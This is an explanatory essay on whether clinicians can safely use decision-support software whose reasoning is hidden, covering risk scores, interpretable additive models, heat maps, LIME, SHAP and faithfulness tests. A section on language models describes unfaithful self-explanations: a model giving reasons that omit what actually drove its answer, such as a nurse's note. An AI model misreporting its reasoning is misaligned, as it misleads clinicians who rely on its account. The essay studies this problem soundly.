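# Whether clinicians can safely use decision support whose reasoning they cannot inspect

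## What clinical decision support does, and what it means not to see its reasoning

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk or a suggested treatment. Researchers have built it since at least the early 1970s, and hospitals now apply it to prescriptions, blood results, scans and written notes. Many of these systems give no reasons that a clinician could check at the bedside, and people who study them disagree about whether clinicians can use such advice safely.

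Suppose a physician in a busy emergency department is treating a 68-year-old man with a chest infection. He has responded to oxygen and fluids, his blood pressure is steady, and a bed is waiting for him on a general ward. The screen shows "risk of deterioration 30%" beside his name, with no further information. The physician can send him to the ward as planned, keep him under observation for a few more hours, or ask for a bed with closer monitoring, which another patient may need.

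Clinical deterioration is an acute worsening that substantially raises a patient's short-term risk of death or serious harm. It happens to up to 5% of hospital patients, according to *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025). Some patients look stable in the emergency department and worsen after they reach the ward, a recognised problem that *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission* (2026) aims to address. The physician therefore has good reason to want a warning, but she cannot tell what this one is based on. If it is based on the low oxygen reading from an hour ago, she has already treated that and can discount the warning. If it is based on a blood result that came back while she was with someone else, she has a reason to act. If it is based on a mistyped heart rate, she has a reason to ignore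 the figure.

### What the clinician sees

The simplest kind of decision support is the rule-based alert, which shows a message when a set condition is met. If a clinician prescribes penicillin to a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a warning appears. The clinician sees only the message but can usually work out the rule from it.

Risk scores turn several measurements into one number. Some are simple enough for a nurse to add up on paper. The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, gives points for abnormal vital signs, and its second version is the standard tool for adult patients across NHS England. It leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) points out. Other scores need a computer. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, sells a model that gives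 patients a score from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that the model recalculates the score every 15 minutes for patients in the emergency department and on the wards. Clinicians get an alert when the score passes a level set by the hospital.

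Image readers take an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the skin and return a label, a score or an outline around a suspicious area, sometimes with a heat map of the regions that influenced the result. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, take notes or a typed question and write a list of possible diagnoses, a summary or a plan. Of the four kinds, only language models produce output that reads like a colleague thinking aloud. A language model can also be part of a risk predictor. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) reports a prospective trial of one such system, a sepsis predictor, on 754 emergency department visits. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, expect the kinds to keep merging, so a clinician may not always know which she is looking at.

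### Secrecy, complexity and the user's own limits

A system is opaque when its user cannot follow how it gets from input to output. This can happen for quite different reasons, and the solution depends on the reason.

One reason clinicians may be unable to see a tool's reasoning is that the vendor keeps the calculation secret. Epic also sells a general warning score, the Epic Deterioration Index, and has not made its structure, parameters or training procedure public, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. A secret calculation can still be simple. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of facts about the patient into a score, with a penalty during fitting that keeps the weights small. Anyone who had the weights could have checked a score by hand. The vendor can solve this problem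 by disclosing the calculation, but it may disclose it only to some people. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that Epic makes full details of the second version's development available to its customers, so a hospital's own analysts can read details that patients and outside researchers cannot.

A physician would learn little, however, from reading the details of that second version. It consists of gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the ones before it, and the score is their combined output. A person can follow any single tree, but following their sum for a given patient is much harder. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, which presents a deterioration score of the same construction, acknowledges as a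 limitation that such models are "complex and difficult to interpret". Deep neural networks, the usual basis of image readers and language models, are more complex still. *Should health care demand interpretable artificial intelligence or accept "black box" medicine?* (Wang, Kaushal and Khullar, 2020) describes structures with millions of parameters. Publishing all of them would not help the emergency physician understand the output. A developer can address this complexity by building a simpler model or adding a second method that explains the output afterwards. Otherwise, the clinician has to rely on evidence other than the model's reasons.

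Some calculations are public and simple but still opaque to the person using them. American doctors commonly use an equation that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from about nine facts, such as age, cholesterol and blood pressure. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that the equation involves only "multiplication and addition". A busy doctor will not work through the arithmetic, and one who has never learned how such equations work may not know how to interpret the weights. A law forcing vendors to publish their models would not give these doctors the time, training or better display they need.

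Shah notes that people want different things from an explanation. An engineer wants to know how the model works in order to repair it, while a clinician more often wants to know what in the patient is causing the risk. An explanation that fully answers the engineer's question can therefore be useless to a clinician treating a patient.

### Sensitivity, specificity and where to set the alarm

A hospital can count how often a system is right even when it cannot inspect the system's reasoning. In an invented example, a hospital follows 1,000 patients, of whom 50 deteriorate, and uses a system that raises an alert when the system estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating at 20% or more.

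| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No alert | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 95 alerts for patients who stayed well are false positives, and the 20 patients who deteriorated without an alert are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients that the system flags, 30 of 50 or 60%. Specificity is the share of the other patients that it does not flag, 855 of 950 or 90%. The positive predictive value, which matters most to a physician looking at an alert, is the share of alerts that are for patients who do deteriorate, 30 of 125 or 24%.

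The operating point is the level at which the alert goes off. If the hospital lowers it to 10%, the system might flag 40 of the 50 deteriorating patients, along with 155 of the others. Sensitivity rises to 80% and specificity falls to about 84%, though the model has not changed. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) observe that a tool that misses deterioration can give staff a false sense of security, while staff may ignore one that alarms too often, or let it draw nurses and intensive care beds away from patients who need them more. In their data on real patients, raising the alarm threshold for NEWS from 5 points to 7 cut the share of readings it caught in the 24 hours before a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care from 51.5% to 31.5%, but raised the share of alarms that were right from 9.5% to 19.1%.

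Researchers generally summarize a model's performance in one figure with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible operating point. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Edelson and colleagues compared the AUCs of six scores across 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospital sites in one American health system. NEWS, which needs no computer, reached 0.829, about the same as one secret commercial score, the Rothman Index (0.828), and higher than the Epic Deterioration Index (0.808). The best was eCART, a boosted-tree model, at 0.895. At least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART, which is a reason to want that result repeated elsewhere but does not affect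 the finding about NEWS. On this evidence, a readable score can perform better or worse than an opaque one, and a hospital has to measure to find out which.

The AUC does not help with choosing the operating point, and that choice can greatly affect how well a model works in practice. Wong and colleagues followed the second version of Epic's sepsis model through 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The AUC looked fairly uniform, at 0.82 to 0.92, but the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and the share of correct alerts ranged from 13% to 26% across the sites. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases than it expected. For this reason, *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) calls for sensitivity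 and positive predictive value at the alert level a hospital would use.

### How physicians came to expect reasons

The expectation that a medical program should explain its reasoning goes back to MYCIN, which could do so. Stanford researchers built it in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections and their treatment. It used if-then rules supplied by experts. It worked backwards from the question it had to answer, trying the relevant rules and prompting the physician for any facts they required.

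*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces part of a consultation. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program then shows the rule it is using. The organism is a rod-shaped, Gram-negative bacterium that can live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the larger goal, identifying the organism, and the rule that connects the two. Typing HOW instead traces a conclusion back to the rules or answers behind it. When the physician asks how the program established that the organism tolerates oxygen, it lists Rule 027 and its weight. When she asks about the Gram stain, it replies that she entered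 it herself, at question 11.

The designers could do this because they had built every rule from 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. It also kept a tree of the goals it had pursued, the rules it had tried and the reason any of them had failed. The explanation was therefore a translated record of the calculation, so a physician who disagreed with the advice could find the step she disputed.

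*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the MYCIN project, recalls that the system's explanations began when Edward Shortliffe, one of its builders, added a command to display the current rule in computer code while he looked for errors. The group then saw that an English version would be useful to physicians. A more important reason for explanations, according to the chapter, is that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they need to understand why a recommendation is appropriate. The chapter also notes that MYCIN could show which rule it had applied but held no knowledge of why the rule's conclusion followed from its conditions. A physician who did not already know the medicine behind a rule therefore learned only that the rule existed.

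The Stanford group later tested its belief that physicians wanted explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible abilities of a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Explaining its decisions rated highest, at 1.42, while never making a wrong diagnosis rated −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

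That goes somewhat beyond the data. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had enrolled in a Stanford course on medical computing and the other 61 came from the surrounding area. They were mostly rating programs they had never used. The survey recorded what physicians said they wanted, but it could not show that patients fare better when physicians get it. Teach and Shortliffe also advised that explanations be "understandable and persuasive", but bad advice can come with a persuasive explanation as easily as good advice can.

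Deep networks have no rules to print. What they learn is spread across their numerical weights, and no command like MYCIN's WHY can turn those weights into a sentence about the patient. A clinician can ask a language model for its reasons and get a well-written paragraph, but the model generates that paragraph the same way it generates the advice, by producing likely text. Nothing guarantees that the paragraph describes how the advice came about, whereas MYCIN's explanations, though clumsy, accurately recorded what the program had done. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent output can convey unwarranted certainty and gives little insight into where an answer came from.

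### What counts as safe

A clinician uses a system safely if patients do at least as well as they would under the clinician alone, counting harm from false alarms as well as from misses. The system's own accuracy is not enough to determine this. Suppose that physicians working alone would have spotted 35 of the 50 deteriorating patients in the table, and that the system flags 9 of the 15 they would have missed. If the physicians act on every alert and otherwise work as before, they catch 44. But the system also fails to flag 14 of the patients the physicians would have caught alone. If the lack of an alert reassures the physicians about 10 of these, the total drops to 34, one fewer than without the system. The system's sensitivity, specificity and AUC are the same in both cases. The difference comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against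 it.

There is less direct evidence on clinicians working with the software than on the software itself. Clinicians often notice subtle signs before an early warning score reflects them, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026), and an alert that arrives after the nurse has called for help adds nothing. Wong and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing when the sepsis model's score crossed its threshold with when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. In the cases the model caught, the score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the site. That is encouraging, but the alerts were live, so some of those orders may have been responses to them, and the study had no group of clinicians working without the model. According to the eCARTv5 paper, even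 good discrimination by its own score may not improve outcomes unless the alert prompts clinicians to do something that helps.

The emergency physician could still know three things about the 30% estimate without seeing the reasoning behind it. First, she could know how the system has performed in tests. Shah gives the example of a model that predicts death within 24 hours, and argues that a clinician deciding whether to call the family needs to know only that nine of the last ten such predictions were right. Second, she could know whether the system is calibrated, meaning that about 30 in 100 patients given a 30% risk deteriorate. This isn't safe to assume, because Dutta and colleagues report that a score of 60 from Epic's sepsis model did not mean a 60% risk. Third, she could know where the system tends to fail. In the same study, the model's AUC for sepsis within eight hours, under one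 common definition, was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. She would still not know whether the 30% came from the oxygen reading she had already dealt with, and much of the dispute over opaque systems is about how much that matters.

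## Models that can be read and explanations added afterwards

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested machine learning on a decision similar to the emergency physician's. The researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models they could train. On one group of patients, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

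Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project had also trained a system that produced readable if-then rules, including one that said pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk of death.

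The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining a network without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they had no way of finding other patterns like it. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, a network might rate them as low-risk too, and nobody would know. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could find its weight for asthma and change it.

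### How an additive model works

In its basic form, logistic regression gives each variable a single weight, so an extra year of age adds the same amount at 30 as at 80. Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, which replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving. A log-odds of 0 is a risk of 50%, and −2.2 is about 10%. Each f is a curve for one variable, showing how much each value of that variable adds to or subtracts from the total. The model adds up the contributions and converts the total into a risk with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)).

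The effect of one variable sometimes depends on another. In the pneumonia data, the youngest patients had the highest risk among those with cancer, while risk rose with age among those without it. Caruana and colleagues' preferred version of the model, the GA2M, therefore adds terms for selected pairs of variables, and a person can read each term as a coloured grid. The fitting software first builds the best model it can from single-variable curves, then ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they account for. For pneumonia it kept 10 of 1,035 pairs.

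For an 82-year-old woman with pneumonia, the model starts with a constant of −2.2, which corresponds to the average risk. On the study's curve for age, being 82 adds 0.20. If her other measurements cancel out, her total is −2.0, a predicted risk of 11.9%. If she also has asthma and the asthma term is −0.6, an invented value, her total falls to −2.6 and her predicted risk to 6.9%, which might be low enough for a hospital to send her home. Without retraining the model, the hospital's experts could delete the asthma term, which would return her predicted risk to 11.9%, or change it to +0.6 because they know asthma is dangerous, which would raise her predicted risk to 19.8%.

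### What the curves revealed

Caruana and colleagues fitted this model to 9,847 patients from one of the 1990s datasets and tested it on another 4,352. Like the older models, it learned that asthma lowers risk. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. As with asthma, the likely reason is that these patients may get care sooner and get more of it. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk on this work, adds that the 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody had suspected it, because the researchers were using the readable rule-based system to find problems in the opaque neural network, and the rule-based system happened not to produce a rule about chest pain.

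The curve for heart rate exposed a flaw in the data. The dataset listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. It contained no values between 40 and 120, so a hospital that entered actual readings of 80 would be relying on a part of the curve that was not based on any patients. A neural network trained on the same data would have the same gap, but there would be no curve on which to see it.

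A clinician can see from a curve what the model has learned, but needs medical knowledge to recognise that something is wrong. The asthma term looks suspicious only to someone who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Other features of the curves are harder to judge. The predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump could reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and that the second could arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump could also be an accident of the fitting. The curves come from correlations, and many would change if someone refitted the model with a variable added or removed. A clinician who mistakes these correlations for causes can therefore draw false conclusions even from a readable model.

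Whether a term is wrong can also depend on what the model is for. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, and asthmatic patients do well under that care. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs a different model. Ordinary testing would not alert the doctor to this, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Caruana points out that including the asthma pattern makes a model more accurate on the test.

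Models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, with 3,956 variables and more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to a given patient's predicted risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the list began with a record of 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. For another with almost the same risk, it began with a series of drugs that pointed to aggressive chemotherapy. With such a list, the emergency physician could answer her question about the 30% by checking whether the old oxygen reading was at the top. The list would not help her notice a bad term that affected other patients.

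### How explanations added afterwards work

A neural network that reads X-rays has no such list of terms. Researchers have developed post-hoc methods that produce an explanation of a single output from a finished model.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM, a popular refinement, instead uses the last convolutional layer, near the end of the network. This layer contains a set of coarse grids that each respond to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, depends on each grid. It then adds the grids together, weighted by these strengths, and keeps only the positive values. The software enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image in colour,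 as in the chest X-ray study *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*. The coloured patches are blurry because the grids have far fewer cells than the X-ray has pixels.

LIME and SHAP are common methods for explaining models that use tables of measurements, though they also work on images. Neither needs access to the model's internals, so a hospital could use them on a vendor's secret model as long as it could submit cases and get scores back. Their disadvantage is that they have to run the model many times.

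LIME makes many copies of the patient's record with small changes, such as a faster breathing rate or a lower temperature. It runs the opaque model on each copy to get a predicted risk, then fits a simple linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the patient's record. The linear model's weights are the explanation. They describe how the opaque model behaves for records close to this patient's and may not hold for other patients. They also depend on how the software varied the record and how close a copy had to be to count.

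SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for an average patient. It predicts 16% when given the man's oxygen reading but not his lactate (a blood measurement that often rises in severe infection), 14% when given his lactate but not his oxygen reading, and 30% when given both. Adding the oxygen reading first raises the predicted risk by 6 points, and adding it after lactate raises it by 16, so oxygen gets the average, 11 points. Lactate gets 9 by the same method. Together they account for the 20 points between 10% and 30%.

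In this example, 10 of the 20 points arise only when both results are present, and SHAP splits them evenly. The physician would see two separate contributions and might not realise that the model was responding to the combination. A GA2M could show the combination as a separate term. SHAP averages over every order in which the inputs could be added. Ten inputs have over 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice the software estimates the average. To calculate a prediction "without his lactate", it usually fills in values from other patients, which can create combinations that no real patient would have.

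A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "if the lactate had been 1.8 instead of 3.4, there would have been no alert". The software finds this change by running the model, so the explanation is true of the model's output. However, many changes might have prevented the alert, and the software picks one. A counterfactual also does not show that lowering the man's lactate would make him safer.

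### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has an independent record of what a deep network used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to test a minimum requirement for a faithful heat map, which is that changing the model should change the map.

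Adebayo and colleagues tested the maps in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer until nothing it had learned was left. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network on them. The network memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compare shuffling the labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the map looks the same after the shuffling, it cannot have been explaining the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

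Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which produces much sharper pictures, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps hardly changed in either case when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using any model. With some other methods, the numbers in the map changed a great deal, but the picture still looked convincing because the object's outline remained visible. A radiologist who judged such a map by eye could think it came from a competent network.

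These experiments used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, and the results depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed this version. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation but does not show that either method is faithful, since a map can change with the model and still describe it badly.

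Another way to test a heat map is to compare it with what an expert would mark. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that researchers led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta did this with seven heat-map methods and ten conditions commonly diagnosed on chest X-rays. All seven methods did consistently worse than radiologists, according to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*. The team concluded that the maps were not reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

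A more recent study of lung cancer on CT, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, had better results with Grad-CAM. Across 912 images, the overlap between the maps and the lesions that radiologists had outlined averaged 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Two areas of equal size score 0.72 when about 84% of each lies within the other. The study tested one model on one disease, so it does not overturn the chest X-ray result, but it suggests that map quality varies with the task.

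Neither comparison measures faithfulness directly. If a map misses the tumour, the method may have described the network wrongly, or it may have correctly described a network that relied on the wrong part of the image. A doctor would want to know about the second problem, and a method that always highlighted the tumour would hide it. A good match with radiologists' markings is therefore reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the map depends on the model.

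Explanation methods also disagree with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most of them looked at the five to ten most influential variables. One of the paper's proposed measures of agreement is the share of these top variables that two explanations have in common. If LIME and SHAP each list five variables and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods with eight models and four datasets, and found that disagreement was common for every type of model and data.

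They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. One of the earlier interviewees described two explanations, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and one in which it counted against refusal. The interviewee said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. Both explanations described the same prediction by the same model, so the interviewee was choosing the one that made financial sense. A doctor who prefers the explanation that makes medical sense would be doing the same, and would never have found the asthma problem.

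### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that trying to explain opaque models is a mistake when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) first argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, one could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is therefore wrong for one person in ten, and the user does not know which people those are.

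This argument alone does not rule out post-hoc explanations, since an approximation can be useful if its errors are small and someone has measured them. LIME, for instance, can report how closely its linear model matches the opaque one near a given patient. Rudin's next point, that two models can give the same outputs while using different information, is harder to answer. An explanation might attribute a patient's high risk to a diuretic when the model had used the diagnosis of heart failure for which doctors prescribe it. Checking that the outputs agree would not reveal the mistake. Rudin would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

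She also argues that people need to see inside a model to combine its output with what they already know. Her example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to add themselves, but some may not know that it is missing. The emergency physician has the opposite problem, because she cannot tell how much to subtract from the 30% for the low oxygen level that she has already treated.

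If readable models were much less accurate, these benefits might not justify using them. Rudin says the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure. Caruana and colleagues provide a medical test of this. They report these AUCs for patients whose data were not used to train the models:

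| Model | Readable | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M did best on pneumonia and was almost level with boosted trees on readmission, which supports Rudin. But logistic regression scored 0.031 lower on readmission, so the choice of readable model matters. The table also includes no neural network. The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, slightly more than the GA2M's margin of 0.014. Some of the researchers had also helped invent the GA2M, so they had reason to fit it carefully.

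eCART outperformed NEWS in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, but this is not clear evidence against Rudin, because NEWS also uses less information and the comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of readability. Someone would have to fit an additive model to the same data as eCART to measure how much performance, if any, is lost by making a model readable.

Rudin adds that readable models can become more accurate because people can see what is wrong with the data and correct it. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from studying the results and reprocessing the data. Similarly, a hospital that saw from the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve that readings were missing could go back and collect them.

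Readable models are harder to build for images, because an additive model needs variables that mean the same thing for every patient, and pixels do not meet that requirement. If a patient stands two centimetres to the left, the pixel that showed the edge of the heart now shows lung, so a doctor could learn nothing from a curve for that pixel's brightness. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy on images, and that readability is much harder to define there. She claims that designers can still build some forms of readability into a network without losing accuracy.

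*MedicalPatchNet*, a 2026 design for reading chest X-rays, is an attempt at a readable model. It divides the X-ray into patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores. A map of the patch scores therefore shows faithfully how each area contributed to the result, without a second explanation method. Its developers compare it with a standard network that has the same underlying architecture, training data and training procedure, which is the right way to measure how the restriction affects performance. The design is only partly readable, though. A doctor can see that a patch in the lower left lung raised the score but not what the network found there. Scoring patches separately could also make it harder to detect conditions that require comparing distant parts of the image, such as an enlarged heart, which radiologists judge by its width relative to the chest.

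### Babic and colleagues' warning

Several regulators and governments have moved towards requiring explanations for opaque models. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, agree with Rudin that explanations added afterwards are a poor remedy. They would drop the demand for explanations but, unlike Rudin, would let doctors use opaque models where these are more accurate.

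Their main concern is what they call "ersatz understanding". A post-hoc explanation may have nothing to do with how the model reached its output, so the doctor feels she understands the model better when she does not. Changing a few pixels, which should make no difference to the diagnosis, can also produce a very different explanation. If something goes wrong, an investigator who relies on the explanation may look for the cause in the wrong place. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), gives some support to the worry about false understanding. It found that heat-map-style explanations improved clinicians' opinions of a system more often than they improved clinicians' decisions.

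Babic and colleagues also object that a legal requirement would lead developers to avoid models that are hard to approximate, even when those models are more accurate. They accept that this matters little for predictions from a few items in a patient's record, where simple models do about as well, but think it matters a great deal for images and genetic sequences. They therefore largely agree with Rudin about tables of patient data but disagree about images, where the answer depends on how much accuracy designs like *MedicalPatchNet* turn out to lose.

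Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce treatment. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to decide which patients could have dialysis, they would want a readable model, even a less accurate one, because patients are entitled to know how a hospital decides who gets care. The emergency physician's case is partly like this, because the bed with closer monitoring might go to someone else. The exception would apply to a hospital that assigned those beds by score.

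They suggest letting doctors change the input and see how the output changes, instead of giving them explanations. A physician could replace the old oxygen reading with the current one and see whether the 30% falls. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that she would choose the change herself. She would learn how much of the risk was due to a fact she had already dealt with, even if the model stayed opaque in every other way. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also favour interaction. They cite the psychologist Robert Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems, in which interactive systems helped people most in making sense of a model but were used least.

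### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can also give reasons for their own output, which Afroogh and colleagues call self-explanation. A clinician might ask why a model suggested a blood clot in the lung and read that the patient has a fast heart rate, low oxygen and a recent operation. Many models also write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because a language model produces each word from the words before it, these steps can influence the answer. But the model might have given the same answer whatever the steps were, and the steps can leave out something that affected the answer.

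If a nurse wrote "?clot" in the notes, the model might suggest a clot because of that remark and then justify the suggestion with the heart rate and oxygen level. Earlier software has taken a similar shortcut. *Beyond Explainability*, an essay by Hackstadt, a student at Santa Clara University, cites a 2021 investigation which found that Epic's original sepsis model relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. A model that repeats clinicians' suspicions gives them no independent evidence, but they will think it does if its written reasons mention only the physiology.

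Researchers can test for this by changing the input, much as Adebayo and colleagues changed the network. They can delete the nurse's remark and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes, and the original reasons did not mention the remark, those reasons were not faithful. They can also alter a finding that the model described as decisive. If the advice stays the same, the finding was probably not decisive. To test a chain of thought, they can insert an error into a step and see whether it carries through to the answer. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so researchers need to repeat each test many times, and a clinician who runs a test once at the bedside will learn little.

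An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument. If the model writes that the patient had an operation nine days ago and that surgery raises the risk of clots, the physician can check the date in the record and already knows about the risk. She then has a reason to order a scan, whether or not the model relied on it. She can use the parts of the explanation she can confirm, but she should not take it as evidence that the model will reason the same way about the next patient.

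A cited source makes some of this checking possible. The clinician can see whether the source exists, supports the claim and applies to her patient. For a fact about the patient, the equivalent is a link to the entry in the record, with its date and time. Both work for claims that someone has written down elsewhere, but not for a figure such as the 30% risk, because no guideline or laboratory report contains the risk for this man.

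Checking whether the source applies takes the most expertise. Hackstadt gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. For a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, it recommended a chemotherapy drug that doctors use only when the cancer has spread there, and cited a study showing the drug was effective. A clinician who checked only that the study existed and had a positive result would have found nothing wrong. To notice the mismatch, she would have had to compare her patient with the patients in the study. Even then, she would have seen only the evidence the system selected, and would have had to search for contrary studies herself.

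## Whether testing can take the place of reasons

A hospital could judge a system only by whether patients do well when clinicians use it, without looking for the reasons behind its output. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. It holds that a clinician is justified in using a system's output once the system has met the standards medicine uses to judge the safety and reliability of drugs and devices. The rival Explanation View holds that the clinician must also have an explanation of why the system produced that output.

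The case for relying on validation has three premises:

1. Doctors accept treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, as long as trials show that they help.
2. Researchers can test an opaque system in the same way.
3. A clinician with good trial evidence that something helps does not also need to know how it works.

If all three hold, clinicians can safely use a well-tested opaque system without its reasons.

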